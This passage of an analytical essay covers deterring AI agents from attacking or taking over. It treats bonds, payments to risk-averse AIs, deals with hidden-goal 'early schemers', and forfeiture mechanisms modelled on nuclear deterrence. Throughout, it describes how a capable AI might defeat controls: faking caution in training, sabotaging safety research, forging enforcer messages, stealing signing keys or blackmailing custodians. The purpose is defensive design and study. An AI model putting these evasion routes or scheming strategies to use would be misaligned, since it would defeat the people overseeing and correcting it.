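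Early failures help only if people draw the right lesson from them. In Bostrom's story, engineers blame the many accidents on poor judgment and make the AI smarter. In Armstrong's, the shopkeeper removes every version of Link that he catches, which leaves the versions that hide their faults best. Gradual progress gives people more chances to notice a problem, but if abilities improve quickly, people may have little time between the first clumsy attempt and a competent one.

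The most direct objection is that an AI whose goals match those of the people it serves has no wish to defect. Some critics of Bostrom add that today's language models are quite general and seem to do what people ask because they were trained to, with no sign that they are waiting for a chance to defect. If the critics are right, W is zero and the bond is unnecessary.

This denies Bostrom's first premise, and it would settle the matter if anyone could verify it. But training can produce an unintended goal that looks right until conditions change. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that researchers trained to collect apples in a game full of monsters, where it also learned to pick up shields. When the researchers moved it to a game without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were useless. While there were monsters, nobody could have told from its behavior whether it wanted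 shields for protection or for their own sake. Similarly, an agent's honesty under a large bond doesn't show whether it would stay honest without one.

Even imperfect alignment helps. An AI that shares most of its owner's goals has less to gain by taking over, so the same bond remains enough to deter it until its chance of success is higher. Even when success is certain, the value of continued cooperation can more easily outweigh that smaller gain.

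## At what level of ability does collateral stop mattering to an AI?

As an AI becomes more capable, its chance of disabling the enforcer, s, rises from almost zero toward certainty. At some level of s, no bond or promised payment will keep the AI cooperating. That level depends partly on how the AI values a modest reward relative to an enormous one. The bond formula assumes that an agent values every dollar equally, so a 10 percent chance of $100 million is worth as much to it as a certain $10 million. Most people would prefer the certain $10 million, and deterring an AI with the same preference would take far less money.

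### An AI that values every dollar equally

Suppose the prize, W, is control of all the resources in the universe, and an AI that values them linearly has an even chance of seizing them. The attempt is worth half of the resources on average, so the AI would prefer a deal only if it offered more than half. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, points out that such a deal could give most of the universe to an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Those resources would also put the AI in a good position to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe that anyone would honor so large a promise.

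The offer must be even larger if the AI doubts it will be paid. Let r be the AI's estimate of the probability that it gets paid if it cooperates. An offer of X is then worth rX to it, while an attack is worth sW, so the offer must be at least sW/r. With s at 50 percent and r at 80 percent, that is 62.5 percent of the universe. When s equals r, the offer must be the whole universe, and when s exceeds r, no offer is large enough.

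### An AI that would settle for less

*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. The suggested target for an AI that ends up with x dollars is the utility function

u(x) = 1 − exp(−αx).

The coefficient of absolute risk aversion, α, sets how quickly extra money loses its value to the AI. Utility rises from 0 toward 1 but never reaches it. At α = 0.01, $100 gives the AI a utility of 0.63, and $500 gives it more than 0.99. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to this AI, so it would rather have $40 for certain.

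Now let this AI choose between attacking and cooperating. A successful attack brings in so much that its utility is practically 1, and a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing, so attacking is worth s. Cooperating brings a payment of x dollars with probability r. The AI cooperates if

r(1 − exp(−αx)) ≥ s.

Rearranging gives exp(−αx) ≤ (r − s)/r, and taking logarithms gives the smallest payment that is enough:

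x = (1/α) ln(r/(r − s)).

In the paper's main example, the AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over and thinks it has a 51 percent chance of being paid. The ratio r/(r − s) is then 51, and its natural logarithm is about 3.93. With α = 0.01, the payment is $393, which the paper rounds up to $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

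An AI with α = 0.000001 is much less cautious. It values a 50% chance of $2,001 at about $1,000, close to the average payoff. It can still be bought off, but for 10,000 times as much as the first AI. The paper estimates this amount at $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, and describes it as affordable for an AI whose work is worth far more.

The next table assumes that the AI is 90 percent sure of being paid.

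| Chance of success s | Linear AI (share of everything) | α = 0.000001 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | $118,000 | $12 |
| 0.5 | 56% | $811,000 | $81 |
| 0.8 | 89% | $2.2 million | $220 |
| 0.89 | 99% | $4.5 million | $450 |
| 0.899 | 99.9% | $6.8 million | $680 |
| above 0.9 | no offer is enough | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

In the last two columns, the price stays low until s has almost reached r, and then no payment is enough. Utility can't exceed 1, so cooperation is worth at most r to the AI, however much money is offered, while attacking is worth s. An AI that thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that its employers will pay will therefore attack once its own chance of success reaches 20 percent. Once the payment is reasonably generous, employers gain more by making it more believable than by increasing it.

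A promised payment resembles a bond because the AI risks losing it by attacking. For a linear agent, future pay deters more than a bond of the same size. For a risk-averse AI this difference almost disappears, because an AI that has already won W gains almost nothing from recovering its bond. The same formula then covers both, where r for a bond is the chance that the custodian returns it to an honest agent.

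Suppose the manager of the $100 million fund had α = 0.000001, trusted the custodian completely and expected no future fees. A bond of $2.3 million would deter it at s = 0.9, and one of $4.6 million at s = 0.99. The linear agent needed $900 million and $9.9 billion, respectively.

### Can developers produce this kind of caution?

Developers could make an AI too risk-averse. Such an AI would take a small sum it was sure of rather than wait for a larger one it might not get. At a risk aversion of α = 0.01, the AI prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 99 percent chance of stealing $10. Above about α = 0.07, it would steal the $10.

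An AI that sells its cooperation for $394 might also sell it to somebody else. *Risk-Averse AIs* answers that outsiders can't make up for a lack of trust by offering more money. If the AI is 51 percent sure that its developer will pay and at most 50 percent sure that a stranger will, it will refuse the stranger no matter how much the stranger offers. But by the same reasoning, a stranger whom the AI trusts slightly more than its developer could hire it for a few hundred dollars.

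The biggest doubt is whether an AI that learned caution in small gambles would stay cautious when it had a real chance to take over the world. Nobody can safely offer that chance in training. The paper suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and then testing on prizes up to $100,000, but acknowledges that a huge gap would remain. It also cites early experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Those results are encouraging, but the models can't have believed that the highest stakes were real.

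An AI that already wanted a great deal and knew it was in training could also fake caution until the training ended. The paper proposes instilling the preference for caution early, before a model can fake it. This might be feasible, since in one experiment the paper describes, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

### How replacement changes the timing

An AI whose chances of a successful attack are improving has reason to wait, but its owners may replace it before it acts.

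Return to a fund manager that values money linearly, and suppose it has posted no bond. It earns w a year, its chance of success grows by s′ a year, and its owners replace such agents at a yearly rate of h. Attacking now is worth sW on average. Waiting brings in pay at a rate of w a year and improves the attack at a rate of s′W a year. It also carries the risk, at rate h, of losing an opportunity worth sW. The agent therefore waits while

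w + s′W > hsW.

Suppose the prize is $100 million, the pay is $2 million a year, and s starts at 10 percent and rises by five percentage points a year. The left side is then $7 million.

| Replacement rate h | s when the agent attacks | Time until the attack | Chance it attacks before being replaced | Chance of a successful theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 12 years | 30% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 5 years | 37% | 13% |
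| 0.5 | 14% | 10 months | 67% | 9% |

Replacing agents faster brings the attack forward by more than eleven years. It also makes an attempt more likely and a successful theft less likely. Investors who care only about losing the fund should replace agents often. Investors may prefer to keep each agent longer if failed attempts also do serious damage.

An agent that stops improving has less reason to wait. If s no longer rises, the left side falls to $2 million. At a replacement rate of 0.1, the agent then attacks at once if its chance of success is above 20 percent.

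The investors could instead promise the agent $20 million when they replace it, provided it has behaved. Being replaced then costs the agent only sW minus $20 million. At a replacement rate of 0.5, the agent waits almost five years, until s reaches 34 percent. The chance that it attacks before being replaced drops from 67 to 9 percent. Like the new democracy's offer to its soldiers, the promise works only if the agent believes it.

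### Deals with AIs that are too weak to win

An AI that expects to be replaced soon, and has little chance of gaining control before then, might welcome such an offer. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) argues for bargaining with these AIs. A schemer is an AI that hides goals its developers did not intend. The paper calls a schemer "early" if it has no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future, directly or through a successor that shares its goals.

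In one hypothetical scenario, a company in March 2028 is using a model with hidden goals. The model sabotages some safety research but never tries to take over, because an attempt would probably fail. In December the company deploys a more capable model, which eventually takes over. A deal with the first model might have exposed the problem in time.

Under the proposed deal, the company donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI demonstrates how it is misaligned, stops its sabotage and reports the security holes it knows about. The trustees can spend part of the money once the company has checked part of the work. Most of it stays in escrow until people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its word.

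The AI could instead help a future AI take over and hope for a reward. But that future AI may have different goals, and it can't agree to anything before it exists. Redwood Research considers it a large advantage for humans that they can negotiate now.

Even an AI that values resources linearly might accept a deal. Suppose an early AI has a 1 percent chance of taking everything and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that humans would keep a promise. An offer of 4 percent of everything would then match its expected gain from attacking. Suppose also that its help would cut a later AI's chance of taking over from 50 to 30 percent. The deal would then raise humans' expected share from 50 percent to about 67 percent, because they would have a 70 percent chance of keeping 96 percent.

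However, no company can credibly promise 4 percent of the universe, so deals are practical now only with AIs that want less. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of a safety task that would lower an AI's own chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 percent. A linear AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe to do it, while an AI with α = 0.01 would do it for $1.99.

Developers also need to be able to verify what an AI offers in a deal. They can watch it evade a monitor or have an engineer reproduce a security hole it reports, but they can't confirm in advance that it will keep a promise not to attack next year. An AI could also hand over some of its hidden access and keep the rest. Deals may be useful only for a short period, because if ability jumps between one model and the next, a company could go from models that ordinary monitoring can control to one whose s already exceeds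 r.

### Would an AI believe the offer?

Redwood Research regards credible commitment as the main obstacle to deals with AIs. AIs aren't legal persons, so they can't sue for payment. Their developers control much of what they see and can train them on documents describing events that never happened. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, warns in the Transformer article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, so AIs will be wary of any offer.

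One reply is that if developers can make an AI believe anything they like, they can probably control it without paying it. If they can't, the AI is good at telling true from false and may recognize a real offer. Redwood Research mentions this argument but doubts that it covers every case. Developers might fool an early AI well enough to stop it from attacking, yet fail to control a later one. They would then have missed the chance to make a deal with the early AI and gained no protection against its successor.

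*Risk-Averse AIs* is more optimistic, mainly because the payments are small. A company can make thousands of them and build a record of paying, and a capable AI will realize that $394 costs the company very little. This argument is good when applied to AIs that want little, but it doesn't make a promise of 4 percent of everything easier to believe.

Paying at once, in a form the company can't take back, would remove most of the doubt about payment. But the AI can't forfeit money it has already spent, so immediate payment works better for one-off help than for a promise of good behavior. Escrow keeps the threat of forfeiture, but the AI must trust whoever holds the money.

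Companies could also stop lying to AIs in certain situations. Transformer describes a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton under which developers would attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate AIs they had deceived in safety tests. AIs would have little reason to trust the tag if a company ever used it on a fake offer. Many current tests rely on models not knowing they are being tested, but companies could keep running most of them if they promised honesty only in tagged messages.

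In at least one real trial, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop deceiving experimenters if it could object openly to tasks it disliked. In some versions, an objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money made no more difference than the chance to take its objection to Fish. For that model, now an old one, having its objection heard seems to have mattered at least as much as the donation, and no formula based on dollars would have predicted its behavior.

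The law professor Peter Salib told Transformer that confessing could leave an AI worse off even if the developer pays it. An AI that reveals bad intentions gives its developer a reason to modify it or withdraw it from use, so the payment also has to make up for that. Rewards for evidence of past scheming could also backfire by encouraging an AI to scheme and save the evidence.

### A threshold that depends on reputation

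A bond can become too small even if an agent has no chance at world domination and gets no more skilled. In the market that Gatta and colleagues model, a better reputation may be enough, because it raises both the agent's future fees and the sum it could steal before starting again under a new name.

In the numerical baseline, the agent earns a fee of 6 percent of the money it handles in each period and could steal 70 percent of that money. Suppose an agent with the best possible reputation handles $100 million per period. On that scale, a newcomer handles $1 million, and starting again costs $5 million. Suppose also that the agent values income one period from now at 90 percent of the same income today, and that reputations change very slowly.

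An agent that handles $40 million earns $2.4 million in fees per period, a stream worth $24 million today. Stealing would bring in $28 million, plus about $0.5 million in later fees under a new name, minus the $5 million cost of starting again. The total is about $23.5 million, so the agent stays honest. At $50 million, honesty is worth $30 million and theft about $30.5 million, so the agent steals. Theft becomes the better choice above about $44.6 million.

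More generally, a better reputation makes theft more tempting when the share of each dollar the agent can steal exceeds the present value of its future fees on that dollar. In the example, the agent can steal 70 cents of each dollar, and the fees are worth 60 cents. If the agent were more patient and valued next period's income at 95 percent of this period's, the fees would be worth $1.20, and a better reputation would make it more reliable.

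The agent can also be required to stake a fraction of the money it handles. In the example with a threshold of $44.6 million, a stake of 8 percent removes the temptation to steal at every level of reputation, if locking up the stake costs the agent 3 percent of the stake per period. Gatta and colleagues also give a simpler threshold that compares only the current period's gains. With the same numbers, the required stake is 61 percent, because this threshold leaves out the fees that a thief would give up.

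Their results on larger stakes are mixed. If locking up money is expensive enough, raising the stake can increase the temptation to steal for an agent that handles a lot of money. They prove that, when reputations change very slowly, raising the stake never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as its fees exceed the cost of the stake. They leave open what happens when the cost exceeds the fees. A larger stake also leads an honest agent to put less effort into its work, because extra business becomes less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

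All of this assumes that a thief always loses its stake. If the agent handling $100 million could block the confiscation half the time, the required stake would rise from 8 to 27 percent. In this example, if the agent's chance of blocking it were above about 70 percent, no stake would be enough, and a larger one would make theft more attractive. This is because locking up a dollar for good costs the agent 30 cents in today's money, while a thief with that chance of keeping its stake would lose less than 30 cents per dollar on average.

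### Why s, r and α are hard to measure

Both s and r are the AI's own estimates, and it may have reason to misreport them. It can gain a better offer by exaggerating its chance of success and its doubts about being paid, but if it plans to attack, it gains by appearing weak and trusting. Redwood Research compares this to the political scientist James Fearon's argument that states fight wars that leave both sides worse off because each side hides what it knows to get better terms.

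Tests of hacking skill give some idea of s, but they don't show how the AI would fare against a particular custodian, and one newly discovered flaw could suddenly raise s. An AI can also overestimate its own chances and attack when the true odds should have deterred it, so even a careful outside estimate of s could lead to a bond that is too small.

Researchers can measure attitudes to risk more directly, but the results don't reduce to a single α. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compared how models value gambles worth between $10 and $10 million on average. At the lowest stakes, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 percent of a gamble's average value to avoid risk, rising to roughly 15 percent at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing at the lowest stakes and about 8 percent at the highest. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral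 at all stakes.

For a rough estimate, suppose each gamble was an even chance of nothing or twice the average. Giving up 5 percent at $10 then corresponds to α = 0.01, and giving up 15 percent at $10 million to about α = 0.00000003. With s at 50 percent and r at 51 percent, the payment needed to prevent an attack would be $393 using the first α and about $129 million using the second. A model with α = 0.01 at every scale would have sold the $10 million gamble for $69. These models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but by much less than the formula implies.

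The kind of task matters too. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that models chose more cautiously when they perceived more risk, but the strength of this response varied between models and tasks, and the ranking of models by sensitivity changed from task to task. A developer who measured α with lottery questions could therefore misjudge how the same model would behave when it controlled a company's servers.

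*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the calculated minimum to allow for such errors. This works well against a mistake about α, since an AI that is ten times less cautious than expected needs ten times the payment. It also covers most mistakes about s and r as long as r is still larger than s, but paying more makes no difference if s is larger.

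## Can forfeiture be put beyond the defector's reach?

An agent that expects to win has little to fear from an ordinary bond, because it also expects to get the bond back. The investors could try to make even a successful attacker lose its bond. For example, they could keep the bond somewhere the agent can't reach, or have software destroy it if the custodian stops responding.

### What surviving forfeiture achieves

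Suppose the manager of the $100 million fund will lose its bond, B, if it attacks, whether it wins or not. It gets the prize, W, with probability s and otherwise ends up with nothing, so an attack yields sW on average. Honesty is still worth B + V. The agent cooperates if B + V ≥ sW, so the bond has to satisfy

B ≥ sW − V.

If the continuation value V is zero, this comes to $50 million at s = 0.5 and $99 million at s = 0.99. If a winner recovers its bond, the figures rise to $100 million and $9.9 billion.

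No real arrangement is certain to work. Let q be the probability that the agent still loses its bond after a successful attack. An attack then yields s(W + (1 − q)B), and the required bond becomes

B ≥ (sW − V)/(1 − s + sq).

The table shows the result for a prize of $100 million and no continuation value.

| Chance q that a winner still loses its bond | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
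| 0 | $100 million | $900 million | $9.9 billion |
| 0.1 | $91 million | $474 million | $908 million |
| 0.5 | $67 million | $164 million | $196 million |
| 0.9 | $53 million | $99 million | $110 million |
| 1 | $50 million | $90 million | $99 million |

If the agent is almost sure to win, even a one-in-ten chance that forfeiture will still happen after it wins (q = 0.1) cuts the required bond by more than 90 percent. The investors therefore don't need a perfect arrangement, but the agent has to believe it could work, because the agent decides based on its own estimate of q.

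### Prizes that no bond can match

The agent still can't post more than it has. If forfeiture always survives, a bond deters the agent as long as s is at most (B + V)/W. For an agent with $10 million and no future fees, that limit is 10 percent, compared with 9 percent under an ordinary bond. With $50 million, the limit is 50 percent, compared with about 33 percent.

Defection sometimes gives an agent power over whatever the bond is paid in. An agent that controlled a central bank could create more dollars than it had lost. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to overwhelm them, raises a similar problem. A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. The paper suggests depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts, or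 increasing the deposit as the economy grows. Artifacts would deter only an agent that cared about them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between people and an increasingly capable AI. Suppose the AI neither needs people nor cares about them, and technology has made resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. In the model, the AI would accept such a deal only if people could otherwise destroy more than a tenth of its potential output. A penalty worth a fifth of that output would be enough. But if the AI's output then grew tenfold and the penalty stayed the same size, it would be worth only 2 percent of that output.

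### A custodian in another country

The simplest design is to give the bond to an independent custodian in a different country from the fund, with different software and staff. The agent then has to defeat two organizations. If the custodian has an even chance of holding out, q is 0.5, and the bond required at s = 0.9 falls from $900 million to $164 million.

The agent can attack this arrangement at several points, because the custodian has to learn of the theft, believe the report and act while it still holds the bond. An agent that can't break into the custodian might instead forge messages from the investors saying that all is well.

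The defector could also challenge the forfeiture in court. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that, since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a contractual penalty is unenforceable in English law if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party in having the contract performed. A $99 million bond that protects a $100 million fund should be much easier to defend than a $9.9 billion one, so forfeiture that survives the defection may help legally as well.

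*Demonstrating Restraint* applies the idea to countries. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips can stay there indefinitely because the owner can keep using them, whereas a country that posted a cash deposit with a repayment date could wait to get the money back and then attack.

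A country strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force. As a partial answer, the paper proposes letting the host destroy the chips as soon as it notices an attack, so the attacker would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time. The paper describes its escrow proposals as speculative and very unlikely to be accepted by the United States today.

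### Several custodians who must agree

Suppose five custodians share control of the bond and four of them must agree before anyone can release it. Taking custodians offline doesn't help the agent, because it needs four signatures. If it has an even chance of capturing each custodian, and the attempts are independent, it captures four or more only 19 percent of the time.

This protection disappears against a very capable agent. An agent with a 90 percent chance of defeating each custodian gets four signatures 92 percent of the time, which is slightly worse for the investors than relying on one custodian. Requiring all five signatures lowers this to 59 percent, but then a single lost key locks up an honest agent's money. And if all five custodians run the same software, the same flaw could let the agent defeat them all.

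The stake's security also depends on which action requires signatures. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) suggests that a system run by AI agents could require human sign-off, through an account with several signers, before it slashes a large stake. This protects honest agents from faulty accusations, but a guilty agent can save its stake by stopping people from signing. If releasing the stake requires the signatures instead, stopping people from signing keeps it locked.

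The agent might bribe the custodians. The *SoK* on economic infrastructure for AI agents, a separate paper from the Tendermint *SoK*, analyzes a randomly chosen committee whose members each post a bond. Bribery doesn't pay if each bond is larger than the attacker's gain divided by the product of the number of approvals needed and the chance that a member who gives a false approval loses its bond. To protect $50 million with four approvals and a 50% chance of punishment, each member must post more than $25 million. The calculation assumes that corrupt members still face punishment when they have enough votes to approve the release. If they can block the punishment, no bond is large enough, so the committee also needs someone to enforce its bonds.

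### Delays before a vote takes effect

If token holders control the bond, a delay between the vote and its effect gives others time to cancel the decision or move the money. Suppose honest holders have a 20 percent chance each day of noticing a malicious proposal and stopping it. Then 21 percent of such proposals survive a one-week delay and about 4 percent survive two weeks.

A delay is useless if nobody is watching or nobody has the power to intervene. Beanstalk's attacker waited a full day in public, and the Tornado Cash attacker hid the dangerous part of the proposal. a16z crypto describes two safeguards that can be added to a delay. Some projects don't let holders vote with newly acquired tokens for a while, so an attacker has to hold them longer and risk discovery. Others give someone a veto. At Nouns DAO, a foundation can veto proposals that pose serious legal or existential risks,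 until the project is ready to replace this arrangement.

The attacker would then target whoever holds the veto. If voters can change the length of the delay, an attacker could first shorten it with a harmless-looking proposal. Delays also slow down honest decisions, so a custodian that needs two weeks to change its rules can't quickly repair a security flaw.

Withdrawals have to be slower than forfeiture, as on Ethereum. *Intercloud* (2026), a design for a decentralized network, limits how fast participants can withdraw their stake, for example to 10 percent a day. If that limit applies to the remaining balance, a $50 million bond still contains about $24 million a week after the agent starts withdrawing.

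### Forfeiture by default

All these designs need someone to act after the attack. A contract can instead make forfeiture the default. Suppose the enforcer sends a signed message every day to confirm that it is working, and software destroys the bond if no message arrives for a week. An attacker that merely disables the enforcer then loses its bond.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar rule. As *Demonstrating Restraint* recounts, any participant could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies on the Council couldn't block them with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognize them, so even an automatic penalty depended on other states to carry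 it out.

An agent facing such a contract would try to keep the messages coming. It could steal the enforcer's signing key, threaten the person who holds it, or take control of the ledger that runs the contract. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for software agents that carry on after their owners die, also treats an owner's silence as evidence of death. Longer silence counts as stronger evidence, and weaker evidence means a longer period for objections. Any authenticated message from the owner cancels the process. In a bond contract, that rule would protect an honest agent whose enforcer had briefly lost its connection, but also a defector that had stolen the key.

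The default doesn't help if the enforcer is working but mistaken. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes contracts that pay an AI agent only after an AI judge has approved its work. Such a contract withholds payment when the judge is offline, but still pays an agent that has fooled the judge.

### The cost of false alarms

An enforcer can go silent by accident, perhaps because of a fire or a lost key. If the chance of this is 1 percent a year, an honest agent with a $10 million bond expects to lose $100,000 a year. With a $99 million bond, the agent expects to lose $990,000 a year and also pays about $5 million a year to tie up the money at 5 percent. The total of about $6 million is still only a little over 1 percent of the $495 million a year that a $9.9 billion bond would cost.

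False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honesty no longer guarantees that the agent gets its bond back. Over ten years, a 1 percent annual risk of a false alarm adds up to nearly 10 percent, which raises a required bond of $50 million to about $55 million. The contract should also cut off the agent's access to the fund at the moment of forfeiture, because after an accidental forfeiture the agent would otherwise still manage $100 million with no bond left to lose.

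*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that very large penalties can backfire for a related reason. In its evolutionary model, people sometimes punish compliant AIs by mistake, while AIs that only appear aligned or escape human control avoid the penalties. In one example, genuine compliance spreads only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56 on the model's scale. Above that range, selection favors AIs that fake compliance or escape. The result assumes that people can still impose penalties.

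The software could limit the damage by responding in stages. It could freeze the fund and the bond after a day of silence, since people can easily undo a freeze, and destroy the bond only after a month. A longer wait gives honest people more time to repair the enforcer, but also gives a thief more time to find the signing key.

### Blackmail

Forfeiture by default lets anyone who can silence the enforcer extort the agent's owner. A criminal could threaten to take the enforcer's network down for eight days unless the owner pays $2 million, which would be cheaper than losing a $10 million bond. If ten agents with bonds of $50 million each rely on the same enforcer, one outage would put $500 million at risk. The enforcer's own staff could make the same threat and carry it out simply by not sending messages.

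The criminal gains nothing directly by destroying a bond, so the threat may be a bluff. But a criminal who threatens many owners has reason to carry out a few threats to make the others pay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to make binding commitments can backfire by enabling such extortion and leaving people no recourse when the stakes are high. Paying the forfeited bond to the investors would make matters worse, because they would then profit by silencing the enforcer.

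Using several enforcers helps, but how much depends heavily on the number of confirmations required. The table assumes a $10 million bond and enforcers that each have an independent 1 percent chance of going silent in a given year.

| Confirmations needed to preserve the bond | Expected accidental loss a year | Enforcers a thief must capture | Enforcers a blackmailer must silence |
|---|---|---|---|
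| The only one | $100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | $10 | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | $3,000 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | $297,000 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two of three enforcers is better than a single enforcer in every column. Requiring all three gives the most protection against theft, but a blackmailer then needs to silence only one of the three.

### What nuclear forces show

Nuclear deterrence is the best-studied case of a penalty that has to survive an attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a force meant to strike back: operating safely and affordably in peacetime, surviving the attack, receiving a decision to retaliate, reaching enemy territory, getting past its defenses, and destroying the targets. A force with a 90 percent chance at each of the last five would succeed only 59 percent of the time. The attacker can also study all six and plan an attack around the weakest.

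Submarines are hard to find, but they are also hard to contact, and an attacker may destroy the communication centers on land. Britain therefore puts the orders on board in advance. *United Kingdom* (Gower 2019), written by a retired rear admiral who oversaw policy for the country's nuclear command system, describes these "last resort" arrangements. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government.

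Forces News lists four instructions that the letters are thought to allow: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgment, or join the American or Australian forces. Pashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* reports that in 2026 the defence ministry said it held no record of these options. But deterrence doesn't depend on what a letter contains, because, as Gower points out, an enemy can't rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation. In the bond formula, q may be well below 1, but the penalty is so large that it still deters.

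The arrangement relies heavily on the crew. British missiles have no electronic locks, and each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch. To guard against a mistake, the commander must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. A custodian that could seize a bond without orders would need similar safeguards.

The Soviet Union automated more of the process. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a 1984 test of the system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. The general staff first sent a radio station part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles. In a war, if the station then lost contact with the staff and detected nuclear explosions, it would launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to missiles across the country. Blair reports that a small team still had to carry out some steps. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull,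 1995) records a different account from Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired Soviet general, who said nobody needed to push a button.

Both accounts describe a system that needed more than silence to trigger it. Korobushin said that it required light, radioactivity and pressure together, and that commanders would switch it on only in a crisis. A bond contract could require both a silent enforcer and a large unexplained transfer from the fund. That would prevent most accidental forfeitures and make blackmail harder, as long as the agent couldn't hide the transfer. Activating the contract only in a crisis would be riskier, because an AI planning a treacherous turn would try to avoid causing one.

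Automatic orders don't protect the weapons. Russian Defense Policy, a blog, quotes the Russian general Viktor Yesin as saying that Perimeter can launch only the missiles that survive the first strike. A penalty also doesn't deter someone who doesn't know about it. The title of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) refers to this problem.

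A force that can survive an attack also has less need to react quickly. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly suspected a false alarm. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a country whose forces can survive an attack is better able to cope with false alarms and deliberate provocation. Likewise, a custodian that expects to survive an attack can spend a week checking what happened, while a fragile one has to seize the bond at the first sign of trouble.

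### When the penalty is money

Seizing a bond is easier than nuclear retaliation in some respects. A country that has lost a nuclear war gains nothing by killing millions of people, so an attacker may doubt that it would retaliate. A custodian loses nothing by seizing a bond. Mistaken seizures are also less serious, because the custodian can return the money and an insurer can replace a destroyed bond. Investors can therefore accept a risk of false alarms that would be intolerable for nuclear weapons.

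But a bond threatens only what the agent has posted, whereas a nuclear power can threaten cities that nobody handed over as security. A missile also does damage whether or not the attacker accepts the launch order as valid. A transfer of money hurts the agent only while other people honor the new balances, and an agent that controls the bank or ledger may be able to reverse it. Destroying something physical, such as computer chips, avoids that problem, though a successful defector might use its gains to buy replacements. Custodians are also harder to hide than submarines, because an honest agent must be able to find them to get its bond back.

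### Has anyone tested this with AI agents?

Several recent proposals include parts of these designs, but no published test seems to have let a capable AI agent try to keep its bond by disabling the enforcer.

Ruan and Zhang come closest to forfeiture by default. In their system, software freezes the suspect work if the human adjudicators don't respond to a warning. This deals with missing adjudicators, but the warning still has to arrive. They pre-registered an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents to study how agents divide work, write their own rules and pursue their owners' goals, and how governance changes with scale. Those aims don't include studying an attack on the enforcer.

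In the theoretical model in *Resourced Authority* (2026), the company that deploys an agent posts a bond, and the system burns it if the agent causes verified harm. An agent that could prevent verification would save the bond. Baxi suggests holding an agent's reward in escrow until verification is complete. This is a safer default because the agent doesn't receive the reward if it disables the verifier. However, losing one reward wouldn't deter an agent that could steal $100 million.

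The nearest AI equivalent to Perimeter appears in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which considers how two great powers could enforce a deal to share future resources. Each could hand decisions to AI systems programmed to retaliate even when retaliation no longer served any purpose, with small responses to small violations. Each would also have to inspect the other's system, since a country could secretly build one that would not retaliate.

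Forethought also considers an AI-controlled military, built jointly by both countries to enforce the deal. In the past, any force strong enough to do this would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought hopes that joint design could make the AI tamper-proof, but accepts that such mechanisms would be largely untested when countries first needed them. An AI enforcer might also share weaknesses with the AIs it was policing, particularly if they all came from the same model.

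Developers could start much smaller by giving a capable agent an isolated copy of the fund, the custodians and the contract, rewarding it for stealing the money and keeping its bond, and counting how often the forfeiture still went through. That would give a first estimate of q, though the estimate would be too high if the agent recognized the test and held back its best method.

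## Can a community strip a successful attacker by starting again without it?

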